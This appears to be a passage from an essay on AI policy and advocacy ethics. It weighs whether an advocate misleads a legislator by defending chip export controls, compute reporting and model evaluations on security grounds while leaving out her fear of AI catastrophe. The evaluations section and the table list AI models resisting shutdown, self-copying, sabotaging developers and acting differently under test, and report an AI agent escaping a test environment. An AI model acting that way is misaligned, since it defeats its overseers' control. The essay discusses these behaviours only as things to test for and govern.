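They can add that the controls have not prevented talks. The Commerce Department tightened them on November 16, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, and the two leaders still reached their agreement on military decisions. This is weak evidence because the agreement didn't require either side to give up chips or slow training runs. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own.

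The argument about scarce chips is much better, but it defends the policy and not the way the advocate argues for it. She could ask for the same controls by arguing that both countries need more time. The dispute then depends on how much the controls slow Chinese developers and how much the talk of competition speeds up everyone, and nobody has measured either well. China's reluctance to buy H200s doesn't settle the dispute, because American pressure may have driven Beijing to build its own chip industry, or Beijing may have wanted one anyway.

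The January 2026 rule suggests a more specific drawback. An advocate who has argued for chip controls only as a way to stay ahead has given legislators no reason to oppose a sale that keeps the United States ahead. If she had also written about losing control of AI, a legislator would at least have known why she found a limit of one half inadequate, though he might not have cared. Still, the reason she gives for this year's bill may influence how he votes on next year's amendment, and therefore what the policy becomes.

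### Compute reporting

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a national defense statute, to require companies to tell the federal government about very large training runs. Section 4.2 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

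Both allies could find their reasons in the order. In section 3, Biden listed the dangerous abilities as help with making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." Companies had to report how they protected training from attackers, who held the weights and what their safety tests had found. The official might care most about stolen weights and the advocate most about test results, but both could use the same report.

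The numbers were provisional, because Biden had told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to collect reports every quarter, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump declared a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." An ally who had supported reporting as a way to protect the American lead could now hear from his own side that protecting it required fewer burdens on developers.

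Other governments have since written thresholds into law. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities," which brings it under rules for systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

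California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets the same threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the European threshold but neither of the American ones.

The duties differ more than the numbers do. California requires developers above the threshold to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It does not require them to announce a training run. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law counts a model evading the control of its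 developer or user as a catastrophic risk. The reports stay confidential, but the office must publish anonymous summaries. The European rule is more useful to an advocate who wants to know about a model before anyone builds it, but one who worries about how a developer uses a finished model internally may prefer California's.

The official would set the threshold high, keep the reports secret and ask cloud companies about their foreign customers. Biden's order had also called for rules on those customers. The advocate would want a threshold that officials can lower quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Someone mainly concerned with protecting consumers might not base the threshold on computation at all. Even a small model can give a child harmful advice, so a regulator could judge that risk better from the number of people who use a product.

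A treaty with China would again divide the advocate and the official. To check that neither country was secretly training a larger model than it had promised, the United States and China would each have to show the other some of what their developers had reported. The advocate might consider this the best use of the register, but the official wanted the register partly so that the United States would know something China did not.

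### Evaluations

In national-security testing, evaluators check whether a model helps someone break into a network, make a pathogen or build a chemical weapon. They may also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. To learn about loss of control, they also have to check whether the model, acting on its own, tries to avoid being shut down, copies itself to another computer, sabotages its developer's work or behaves better when it detects a test. Some tests serve both purposes, because a model that can break into networks is useful to a criminal and also harder to contain.

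The two purposes call for testing at different times. A test for help with pathogens can wait until shortly before release if outsiders can't use the model until then. But a model can escape its developer's control before the company sells it, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The advocate would therefore want tests before a company uses a model internally, and perhaps while it is still in training.

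The allies may also want opposite responses to the same test result. Suppose a new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in computer networks. The advocate sees this as a reason to delay the model, while the official may see it as a reason to keep the model from foreign customers and give it to American cyber forces as soon as possible. Both supported the test, but the law also has to state what happens after the result, and they disagree about that.

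The US government's testing institute has moved between these purposes. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, it and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and cyber abilities, the strength of its safeguards, and skill at software and AI development. People who fear loss of control care about that last skill because a model that can do AI research may speed up the arrival of more capable ones.

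On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," to compare American and foreign systems, and to oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Officials could still test for loss of control, but the focus on "demonstrable" risks made this harder to justify because most people then knew of that danger from forecasts.

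By late 2026, loss of control had become easier to demonstrate. The center, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, developers should confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and should notify the government. Two security agencies also helped write the practices, so the official and the advocate may have moved closer on this subject.

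The center is in a weak position to act on either purpose. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

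In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The government's wider testing plans are also hard to examine. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

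The Associated Press story compares the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Consumer groups would probably want AI test results published too. The official would classify some of them, because a description of how a model attacks a network could help an enemy. The advocate might accept secrecy for the details of an attack. But if a model had deceived its testers, she would want other developers to know, including those in China, because an AI system that escaped control there could harm Americans too.

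| Policy | Rationale | Favored design | Point of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Military advantage over China | Deny the best chips and restrict renting; relax only when newer chips preserve the lead | Refuses a treaty that gives up the lead |
| Export controls | Chinese dependence on American technology | License second-tier chips, with limits on volume | Permits sales that people with the other two rationales may oppose |
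| Export controls | A slower race | Limit total computing power and control model weights until developers can keep advanced systems under control | May trade the controls for inspected limits on both countries |
| Compute reporting | National security | High threshold, secret reports, information on foreign customers | Won't show the register to China |
| Compute reporting | Loss of control | Threshold that officials can lower quickly; early notice; coverage of internal models | Would share information to verify a treaty |
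| Compute reporting | Consumer protection | Duties based on users and types of product | Sees little use in a threshold based on computation |
| Evaluations | National security | Tests of cyber, biological and chemical abilities before release; some results classified | May want a model with strong cyber abilities for military use |
| Evaluations | Loss of control | Tests of deception, escape and sabotage before internal use | Treats the same abilities as a reason to delay the model |
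| Evaluations | Consumer protection | Tests of ordinary products, with public results | Opposes secrecy that the national-security rationale may require |

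## When silence about one's reasons becomes misrepresentation

Even if the advocate and the legislator want the same bill, her memo may leave him with a false belief that affects his vote. Premise 5 of the defense is that it doesn't. Whether that is true depends on what she writes, what she leaves out and what he infers from both.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies if she makes a statement to someone that she believes is false, intending him to believe it is true. He need not believe the statement, and it need not actually be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies, on this definition, when he tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to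 be there.

On this definition a lie requires a statement, but silence can count as a statement if people have a convention that makes it one. In *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror in California did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury. People have no such convention for a two-page memo, so leaving a reason out of one doesn't count as a statement.

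A person can also mislead with the truth. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary didn't lie, because she believes what she said, but she tried to make John believe falsely that she hadn't seen Valentino.

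The philosopher Paul Grice explained how remarks like Mary's work. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, saying as much as the conversation needs and keeping to the point. If her words don't seem to answer the question, listeners infer a further meaning that does, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher recommending a student for a job in philosophy writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher could easily have said more.

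The legislator may read the memo in the same way. The advocate had two pages to make her case, so he assumes she used them for her best reason and concludes that nothing about the bill matters more to her than China's army. She never wrote that, and whether she implied it depends on what they both expect of a memo. If he expects advocates to choose reasons that appeal to the reader, he will infer very little about her own priorities.

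Custom can make a false statement harmless. A servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" may mean only that she doesn't want company, and a visitor who knows the custom isn't deceived. But the servant has to believe that this visitor knows it. Many people in Washington may now hear an appeal to competition with China as a customary way to open a request, but a first-term legislator may not.

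Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, accepts that misleading differs from lying but doubts that it is generally better, as advocates sometimes assure themselves it is. For example, a dying woman might ask her doctor about her son, who was well yesterday but has since been killed. The doctor can lie and say that the son is fine, or say truthfully that he was fine yesterday. It is hard to see how the second answer is morally better. Saul makes an exception for settings such as courtrooms, where a lawyer is responsible for asking the next question. A legislator who questions witnesses at a hearing is in a similar position, but one who reads a memo alone has no one to question.

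Some definitions also include withholding information. Ellin, in a passage that *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes, treats deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. Others go further and call it lying. Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth summarizes, define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others," which includes dodging questions. These broad definitions are reasonable for judging a person's character, but the narrow one is more useful for examining a memo, because its author might lie, mislead and withhold on the same page and would need to correct each in a different way.

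### From silence to denial

An advocate has at least seven ways to deal with a reason she would rather not discuss. They run roughly from least to most suspect.

1. *Silence.* She asks for a vote and gives no reason.
2. *Stressing a true secondary reason.* "The bill would keep advanced chips from China's army."
3. *Arguing openly from the listener's premises.* "You put military advantage first. By that standard, the bill deserves your vote, although I would weigh things differently."
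4. *Implying that the offered reason is the operative one.* When the legislator asks what brought her group to chip policy, she replies that China's army is modernizing quickly.
5. *Calling the offered reason sufficient when she thinks it is not.* "The military benefit alone is worth the cost."
6. *Asserting a reason she believes false.* She writes that China cannot build a certain missile without the chips, although she has read that it already does.
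7. *Denying the operative reason when asked.* "No, we have no other interest in the bill."

On the traditional definition, she lies only in the last three cases. In the fourth she does what Mary did to John.

The order is debatable. Someone who cares mainly about openness would put the third act first, since it tells the legislator more about her than silence does. It comes after the second because using a premise she doesn't fully share gives her room for abuse. The fifth act may also be worse than the sixth, because the legislator's staff can look up the facts about missiles but not what she thinks is sufficient. Denial comes last because she can no longer plead lack of space, and the legislator has shown by asking that he wants to know.

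The memo as written belongs under the second heading. It could easily slip into the fourth or fifth with one careless sentence.

### The same bill in numbers

An example with invented units makes the fifth act easier to recognize. In this example, all the chip bill's drawbacks, including lost sales and enforcement, total 10. The advocate and the defense official agree on this total but disagree about the benefits.

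| | Security benefit | Catastrophe benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 4 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Official | 15 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Given these estimates, each is right to support the bill. But on security alone, the advocate would count it as a loss of 6. If she writes that security alone justifies the cost, she is claiming something she believes is false. The claim may be true, since the official believes it and may know more about armies than she does. But she would still be misrepresenting what she believes, as Sartre's prisoner did.

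She can honestly tell the official, "On your estimate, you should support this bill," because his estimate of 15 exceeds the cost of 10 and she hasn't claimed the 15 as her own. This is close to what Rawls called reasoning from conjecture. She can also honestly write that the bill would improve security, because 4 is above zero, or that security is one reason among several. "Congress should pass this bill to protect American forces" is harder to classify. It contains no figure and no word like "alone," but most readers would take it to mean that protecting American forces is reason enough.

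Whatever the exact numbers, an advocate who would not support the policy without her operative reason must think its other benefits are less than its cost. If she leaves that reason out of a memo, the memo can cite only those other benefits, so she can't believe that it justifies the policy, even if she believes every fact in it.

This holds only if reasons add up in a simple way, and it depends on what "support" means. Suppose she had put the security benefit at 12. She would then think the bill worth passing for security alone, by a margin of 2, but might never have spent three years on it for so small a gain. Her worry about catastrophe would explain her career, but she would approve of the bill without it. She could therefore sincerely say that security justifies the bill. Several smaller reasons could also be enough. If she valued security at 4, shorter waits for American chip buyers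 at 3 and less surveillance abroad at 4, the total would be 11, and she could defend the bill on those grounds without mentioning extinction. Before the author of the memo writes that her stated reasons justify the bill, she has to work out whether they would be enough for her.

### Support read as testimony

Now suppose a legislator puts the security benefit at 8 and has never thought about catastrophe. Since the cost is 10, he plans to vote no. He reads the memo and learns nothing about chips that his staff hadn't told him, so his estimate stays at 8.

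But he knows that the advocate has studied chips for years and supports the bill. Because she writes only about security, he assumes that she puts the security benefit above 10, and he guesses 14. He trusts her judgment as much as his own, so he averages 8 and 14, gets 11, and votes yes.

Her actual estimate was 4. If he had known that, the same averaging would have given him 6, and he would have been surer of voting no on security grounds. Although every sentence in the memo was true, he took her support as expert evidence of a high benefit, when her opinion was evidence of a low one.

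Premise 5 concerns the belief that the advocate's silence creates, so it fails whether or not she intended him to draw the inference. She deceived him by Ellin's standard if she expected and wanted him to draw it, but she is less to blame if the possibility never occurred to her.

Suppose she had given him both of her figures. His security estimate would have fallen to 6, leaving a gap of 4. If he gave a weight of one fifth to her catastrophe estimate of 20 and four fifths to his own estimate of zero, he would add 4 and break even. If he gave her estimate more weight, he would vote yes for reasons he understood. If he gave it less, he would vote no, and only in this case does her silence change his vote.

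A long list of supporters can make the error worse. If ten groups sign a letter about security, and eight share the advocate's estimates while two share the official's, their average security estimate is 6.2. A legislator who sees ten expert groups agree that the bill is worth its cost on security grounds will probably be more confident of that claim than he was after one memo, even though only two of the ten believe it.

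None of this happens if his own staff study the chips and estimate the benefit at 11, or if he regards her as a partisan and gives no weight to her support.

### The strict view

Connor Leahy, an opponent of building ever more powerful AI, and a co-author who signs as Gabe had been talking to politicians, investors and researchers about halting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work people do. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they complained that many people in AI safety had told them privately that a halt would be best but was infeasible, and so promoted weaker measures. These people avoided saying anything that would make them look extreme, while taking care not to state outright falsehoods.

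Leahy and Gabe call this lying. In their view, a person who hides her beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe false things is a liar, whatever her intentions and however it feels to her. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to adopt safeguards as its models become more capable. They write that many safety researchers endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private wish for a halt. Others then told Leahy and Gabe that the two of them were in the minority and that most of the community believed there was an acceptable way to continue. If their account is right, people had taken researchers' support for a second-best policy to mean that the researchers thought it was good enough.

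They also argue that each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak, and that junior staff copy what leaders and funders do. They want everyone to state their true beliefs about "grave matters" publicly, even if they lose some influence by doing so.

Leahy and Gabe use stronger language than their evidence supports, since they rely on private conversations that readers cannot check. One commenter on the post asked whether most people at the organizations really held the belief they were supposed to be hiding, and feared that the proposed norm would lead people to accuse those who genuinely disagreed of secret dishonesty. The post accused the researcher Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence," but another commenter pointed out that he had just published his view. That view was more complicated than his apparent silence suggested. He thought a well-enforced global pause could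 reduce the risk significantly if the world were united behind it, but that a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects.

The most popular comment defended compromise with an analogy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 may campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and she deceives nobody unless she misstates her preference elsewhere. This seems right, but it helps the memo's author less than it appears to. The wage campaigner has settled for less of what she and her audience presumably both want, which is to help low-paid workers, whereas the advocate has substituted one reason for another.

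*on lies and liars*, a follow-up, reports a critic's argument that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be redundant if omissions were lies. Its author found the argument disappointing. The critic has a point about the word "lie." But the oath also shows that people ask for more than the absence of lies when an omission could do serious harm, so it is a poor argument for thinking omissions innocent.

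The comments include a case between silence and denial. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, Altman said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world." The commenter calls this a lie of omission, assuming that Altman's worst fear was still extinction. It was not a lie by the traditional definition, and Altman had hardly concealed his earlier remark, since the senator had just read it aloud. But his answer was much vaguer than the question, and someone who missed the quotation could have thought he was mostly worried about unemployment.

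### Whether the argument is all that counts

On the opposite view, an argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever makes it, so a legislator who wants to know whether chips help China's army should study the chips and the army, and the advocate's feelings about extinction are irrelevant. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, quotes the legal philosopher Martin Golding making a similar point about judges. Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge didn't sincerely hold the reasons in his opinion, but that whether the decision is justifiable depends on how well the judge has reasoned.

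This view is attractive partly because it discourages people from attacking motives, and it is correct about arguments. If the bill's true security benefit is 15, the legislator should vote for it on security grounds, and the advocate's estimate of 4 is wrong. Hiding her estimate would then have led him to the right decision.

But he doesn't know that the true figure is 15. If he did, he wouldn't need anyone's opinion. Her estimate is useful to him because the facts are uncertain and she has studied them. An advocate who invites him to rely on her expertise therefore can't also say that her opinion is irrelevant.

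*Motive Matters*, a paper on insincerity in liberal politics, raises a different objection. It describes a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, and who would otherwise not oppose it, or would oppose it less. Reasonable people can oppose the policy, but this man is not reasoning with his fellow citizens, even if he borrows a reasonable opponent's argument. The paper distinguishes people who disagree "for good reasons" from people who only disagree "with good reasons." The example is persuasive about the man, but his motive does not weaken the argument he borrows. The example also depends on that motive being ugly, and the advocate has nothing to be ashamed of in wanting to prevent extinction. The objection applies to her only in that she, too, could offer a good reason without acting on it.

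### Sincerity without full disclosure

Schwartzman, a legal scholar, takes a position between these extremes. He first distinguishes sincerity from candor. A sincere speaker intends to say what she says and believes it. Candor can mean either saying enough to avoid knowingly misleading people or disclosing everything relevant. Saint Athanasius, for example, was sincere but not candid in either sense when he was rowing on a river and met his persecutors coming the other way. They asked where the traitor Athanasius was, and he said "Not far away" and rowed on.

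Schwartzman then imagines a judge who thinks two legal reasons each suffice to decide a case. The judge prefers the first because it would develop the law in a direction he likes. His two colleagues think the first is wrong and accept only the second, so he writes a unanimous opinion based on the second and never mentions the first. Schwartzman thinks the judge has done nothing wrong, because a judge owes the people subject to his decision a reason he believes is sufficient, but it need not be the one he prefers. He may discuss other reasons, but he must not assert as his own any reason he thinks insufficient.

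Schwartzman can use this rule to answer Golding. A judge can happen to give a sufficient reason without believing it is sufficient, but he is more likely to find one if he offers only reasons that he thinks are sufficient. In addition, the public can criticize the real grounds of a decision only if the judge states them. If he publishes a different reason, critics may refute it without addressing what convinced him.

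The example is a precedent only for the advocate who put security at 12. As in the memo, the judge keeps quiet about the reason he likes best in order to bring others along, but each of his two reasons was sufficient. An advocate who omits an operative reason is always left with reasons she thinks insufficient.

Judges also use the power of the state, and Schwartzman's 2008 argument rests on what they owe the people they can coerce. He later extended the requirement to citizens and officials generally. Bistagnino, in *Deliberation without sincerity*, quotes his rule that people ought to advocate a proposal only if they believe some reason supports it and publicly assert that reason as sufficient. They may keep other reasons to themselves. An abstract of the work in *Two papers on Public Reason* (2010) shows that he rejected both a more demanding rule about motivation and a weaker one that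 required only private sincerity. So he would ask whether the advocate thinks the safety of American soldiers is enough to justify the bill, rather than whether fear for them motivates her. At 4 against 10, she does not think it is enough.

Schwartzman argues that citizens who give insincere reasons fail to show one another respect, and that public debate loses much of its value for finding out what is true if everyone expects insincerity. Bistagnino doubts both arguments. She notes that Schwartzman also defends reasoning from conjecture, and objects that if respect permits people to argue from premises they reject, it can't always require them to offer reasons they believe. Her objection is weaker if the speaker says openly whose premises they are, because someone who says "on your estimate" asserts only what follows from that estimate. She also asks why debate should improve when people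 hold back reasons they don't believe, if its purpose is to test positions and any reason might help. This question has some force for a seminar, where everyone has time to examine every argument, but less for a legislator who has to trust other people's judgment of which arguments deserve his time.

Bistagnino would replace sincerity with reliability. Her proposal lets people behave strategically, which means promoting a policy to achieve a further aim that is compatible with the reason they give. If the aim is incompatible with that reason, they are cheating, which she rules out. The advocate wants a slower race and gives China's military threat as her reason. These are compatible as far as this bill goes. But if she writes that the United States must keep its lead in AI, while hoping that it will use up the lead by slowing down, she comes close to what Bistagnino calls cheating. This would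 be harder to detect with any of the other rules, since she might sincerely believe that a lead has some military value.

### The convergence theorists' answer

Convergence theorists hold that sincerity allows people to support the same law for different reasons. Under Billingham's rule, a law's supporter must believe that she is justified in endorsing it and must not believe that it cannot be justified to someone else. The advocate meets the first condition with her net benefit of 14, and she meets the second toward the official if she regards his estimate of 15 as reasonable. Neither condition requires her to offer him a reason that she herself finds sufficient, so Billingham's rule gives her more freedom than Schwartzman's.

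Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, adds that proposing a law differs from demanding that others obey it. A citizen who argues from her own convictions explains what moves her and treats her listeners as people who respond to reasons. They can still reject the proposal. Tyndal sees a further advantage in her making her genuine view public.

That advantage makes his argument an awkward defense of the memo. Tyndal defends someone who openly gives a reason others don't share, such as an advocate who tells a skeptical legislator that she fears extinction, whereas the memo's author withholds such a reason. The convergence theorists show that her coalition can be legitimate, but Tyndal's argument supports disclosing her reason.

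Tyndal still thinks sincerity matters as a protection against manipulation. In his example, Ari tells Sky that her own beliefs commit her to a policy. He knows her beliefs are badly formed and the inference is invalid, but he makes the argument because it works. An advocate could do something similar without saying anything false. In the numerical example, the official might have reached 15 by counting the same shipment of chips twice, when the corrected figure is 8. If the advocate has noticed this and still writes "on your estimate, you should support this bill," she is saying something true about his arithmetic while exploiting a mistake in it. If his estimate is higher than hers only because he thinks a war is more likely, she can disagree and still leave the judgment to him. Arguing openly from his premises is honest only when she has no reason to think he would withdraw them after a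 brief explanation.

### Five tests for a draft

An advocate can put five questions to a draft before she sends it.

- *Belief:* Does she believe every statement in it?
- *Sufficiency:* If she says or suggests that the offered reasons justify the policy, does she think they do?
- *Direct question:* If the legislator asked about her other reasons, would she tell him the truth?
- *Reliance:* Would he still decide the same way if he knew her operative reason and what she thought of the offered one?
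- *Disclosure:* If she added at the bottom, "I would not support this bill except for the risk of extinction," would everything above still read as honest?

In each case, "yes" is a pass. The table applies the tests to the seven acts, using the examples given earlier.

| Act | Belief | Sufficiency | Direct question | Reliance | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Pass | Pass | Depends on her answer | Depends on what he infers | Pass |
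| Stressing a true secondary reason | Pass | Pass if she presents it as one reason among several | Depends on her answer | Fail if he reads her support as a high estimate | Pass |
| Arguing openly from the listener's premises | Pass | Pass | Depends on her answer | Pass unless she is exploiting an error | Pass |
| Implying that the offered reason is operative | Pass | Depends on her wording | Fail | Fail if he relies on her motive | Fail |
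| Calling the reason sufficient when she thinks it is not | Fail | Fail | Depends on her answer | Fail if he relies on her judgment | Fail |
| Asserting a reason she believes false | Fail | Fail if she rests the case on it | Depends on her answer | Pass if he checks the claim and ignores it | Pass |
| Denying the operative reason when asked | Fail | Depends on her wording | Fail | Fail if the answer affects his vote | Fail |

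The tests most often give different results on belief and reliance. The legislator who averaged his estimate with the advocate's had read only true statements, but relying on her still led him astray. The invented missile claim, by contrast, may have no effect, since his staff may catch the error and he may vote on other grounds. The claim is still a lie, and she deserves no credit if his staff is competent enough to catch it.

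An advocate who discloses her motives can also say things she doesn't believe. She might announce in her first sentence that she fears extinction and then make up facts about missiles. Leahy and Gabe's norm would make advocates more open about what they think, but a legislator would still have to check their figures.

An advocate's willingness to answer direct questions helps only if someone asks. A legislator who has never heard of catastrophe-focused advocates has no reason to ask whether he is dealing with one. The advocate may sincerely intend to answer truthfully if asked, while being fairly confident that the legislator won't ask.

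Reliance is the most important test for premise 5. It is also the hardest to apply, because the advocate can't see how the legislator will use her memo, though she can make a reasonable guess. If his office has three specialists on chips and often sends back corrections, her endorsement probably counts for little, and she can offer the true secondary reason without further disclosure. If he calls her before difficult votes to ask what she would do, he is relying on her judgment, and she should tell him that she thinks the security benefit alone would not justify the bill.

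## Whether agreement needs silence

The advocate may answer that she would lose the vote if she told him. None of the five premises depends on this, since silence could be legitimate even where nobody needs it. But the memo is easier to excuse if the agreement would collapse once people gave their real reasons. Two recent coalitions, however, let their members disagree in public, and one British campaign starts with the risk of extinction when it talks to lawmakers.

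### Two coalitions with public differences

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a statement on superintelligence on October 22, 2025. (Its press release is now dated March 2026, but O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported the launch on the day.) Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing it until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in."

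According to Transformer, the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* include the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The statement's demand contains no reasons, but a paragraph of context above it lists concerns that other people have raised, from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and "even potential human extinction."

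Several signatories gave their own reasons in the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, pointed out that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Tens of thousands of people signed later, when they could read all these reasons first. The count has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

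So people can state the fear of extinction openly and still attract allies who have other reasons. It is less clear that they all want the same policy. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same press release that experts want to ban superintelligence. Nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus or how the public would express its consent. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected that the statement lacks specifics, while the writer Scott Alexander defended it. The organizers say the statement's purpose was to create common knowledge that many prominent people oppose a rush to superintelligence, which doesn't require the detail of a bill.

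The second coalition produced a longer text. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the heading "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026." AI Chief's *AI's political resistance rises* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, dates the meeting to early January. The organizers' date is probably right, since it appears on the document. About ninety people attended and learned the full guest list only when they entered the room. The institute released the declaration on March 4.

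It contains 33 principles, and some are quite specific: powerful systems must have an off-switch, companies must label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and executives should face criminal penalties for systems that cause catastrophic harm. The 33 also include the October demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Others rule out very little, such as the principle that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly."

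The backers are at least as varied as in October. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the protest group PauseAI. One backer, Project Liberty Institute, says in a note next to its name that it supports the vision but thinks some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration."

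The organizers took some care to separate the principles from the reasons for them. The signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, while the preamble, which gives the reasons, bears only the institute's name. *Keep The Future Human* (2026), another of the institute's sites, also credits the preamble to the institute. A teachers' union can therefore endorse the off-switch without endorsing the preamble's attack on a "race to replace" humanity.

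But neither the preamble nor the principles mention extinction. They come close, with warnings about systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown and a principle against irreversibly limiting humanity's future options. Some signatories had campaigned about extinction for years, and the institute had named it in October, so the omission concealed little. Still, it means the declaration provides weaker evidence than the statement does that a coalition can survive mentioning extinction.

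The declaration also avoids some conflicts by adding clauses. People who want to protect children and people who fear losing control of AI want different tests, so it calls for mandatory testing of chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts, and mandatory review of highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. Both groups can sign, but legislators could enact the first requirement and drop the second. A union that accepted the second only to get the first would have little reason to object.

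The institute cites polls to show that the public agrees. In its survey of 1,004 likely voters, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The small gap suggests that the more drastic policy isn't unpopular. But the institute commissioned the poll to support its campaign, and the figures concern policies, so they don't show whether voters would like the prohibition less if its supporters talked about extinction.

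### Allies who share only a word

An alliance could also easily rest on a misunderstanding about what a key term means. Gordon-Levitt says that systems which imitate humans, groom children and serve advertisements are what the big technology companies "mean when they talk about building 'Superintelligence.'" The statement he signed defines the term differently. A developer could build a superintelligent system for designing chips that never speaks to a child, and a chatbot far below superintelligence can do children a great deal of harm. If he mainly wants to stop harmful chatbots, the prohibition would miss most of them. He may well fear both, since four sentences for a press release may not give his whole position.

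In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch called this pattern a conflationary alliance. Its members unite around a word that they understand differently, and they have an incentive to leave the differences alone because they could lose allies by clearing them up. Critch's example was the word "consciousness." He had asked about thirty people what they meant by it and got many different answers, although they tended to agree that consciousness mattered.

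"AI safety" can work the same way. A parent may take it to mean that chatbots won't encourage a teenager to harm himself, a defense official that foreign spies can't steal a model, and the advocate that people can still switch the system off. All three may applaud a speech in favor of AI safety without agreeing on anything the government should do.

Members of an incompletely theorized agreement share at least something particular, such as a license requirement for a certain chip, while members of a conflationary alliance may not. One can tell the two apart by replacing the shared word with what each member means by it and asking whether they would all still sign. The official and the advocate can both sign "no chip above this performance goes to China without a license," whatever they think about extinction. But if "safe AI" in a bill became "AI that its operators can always shut down,"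 the parent might no longer sign, because the new wording leaves out the parent's concern about teenagers.

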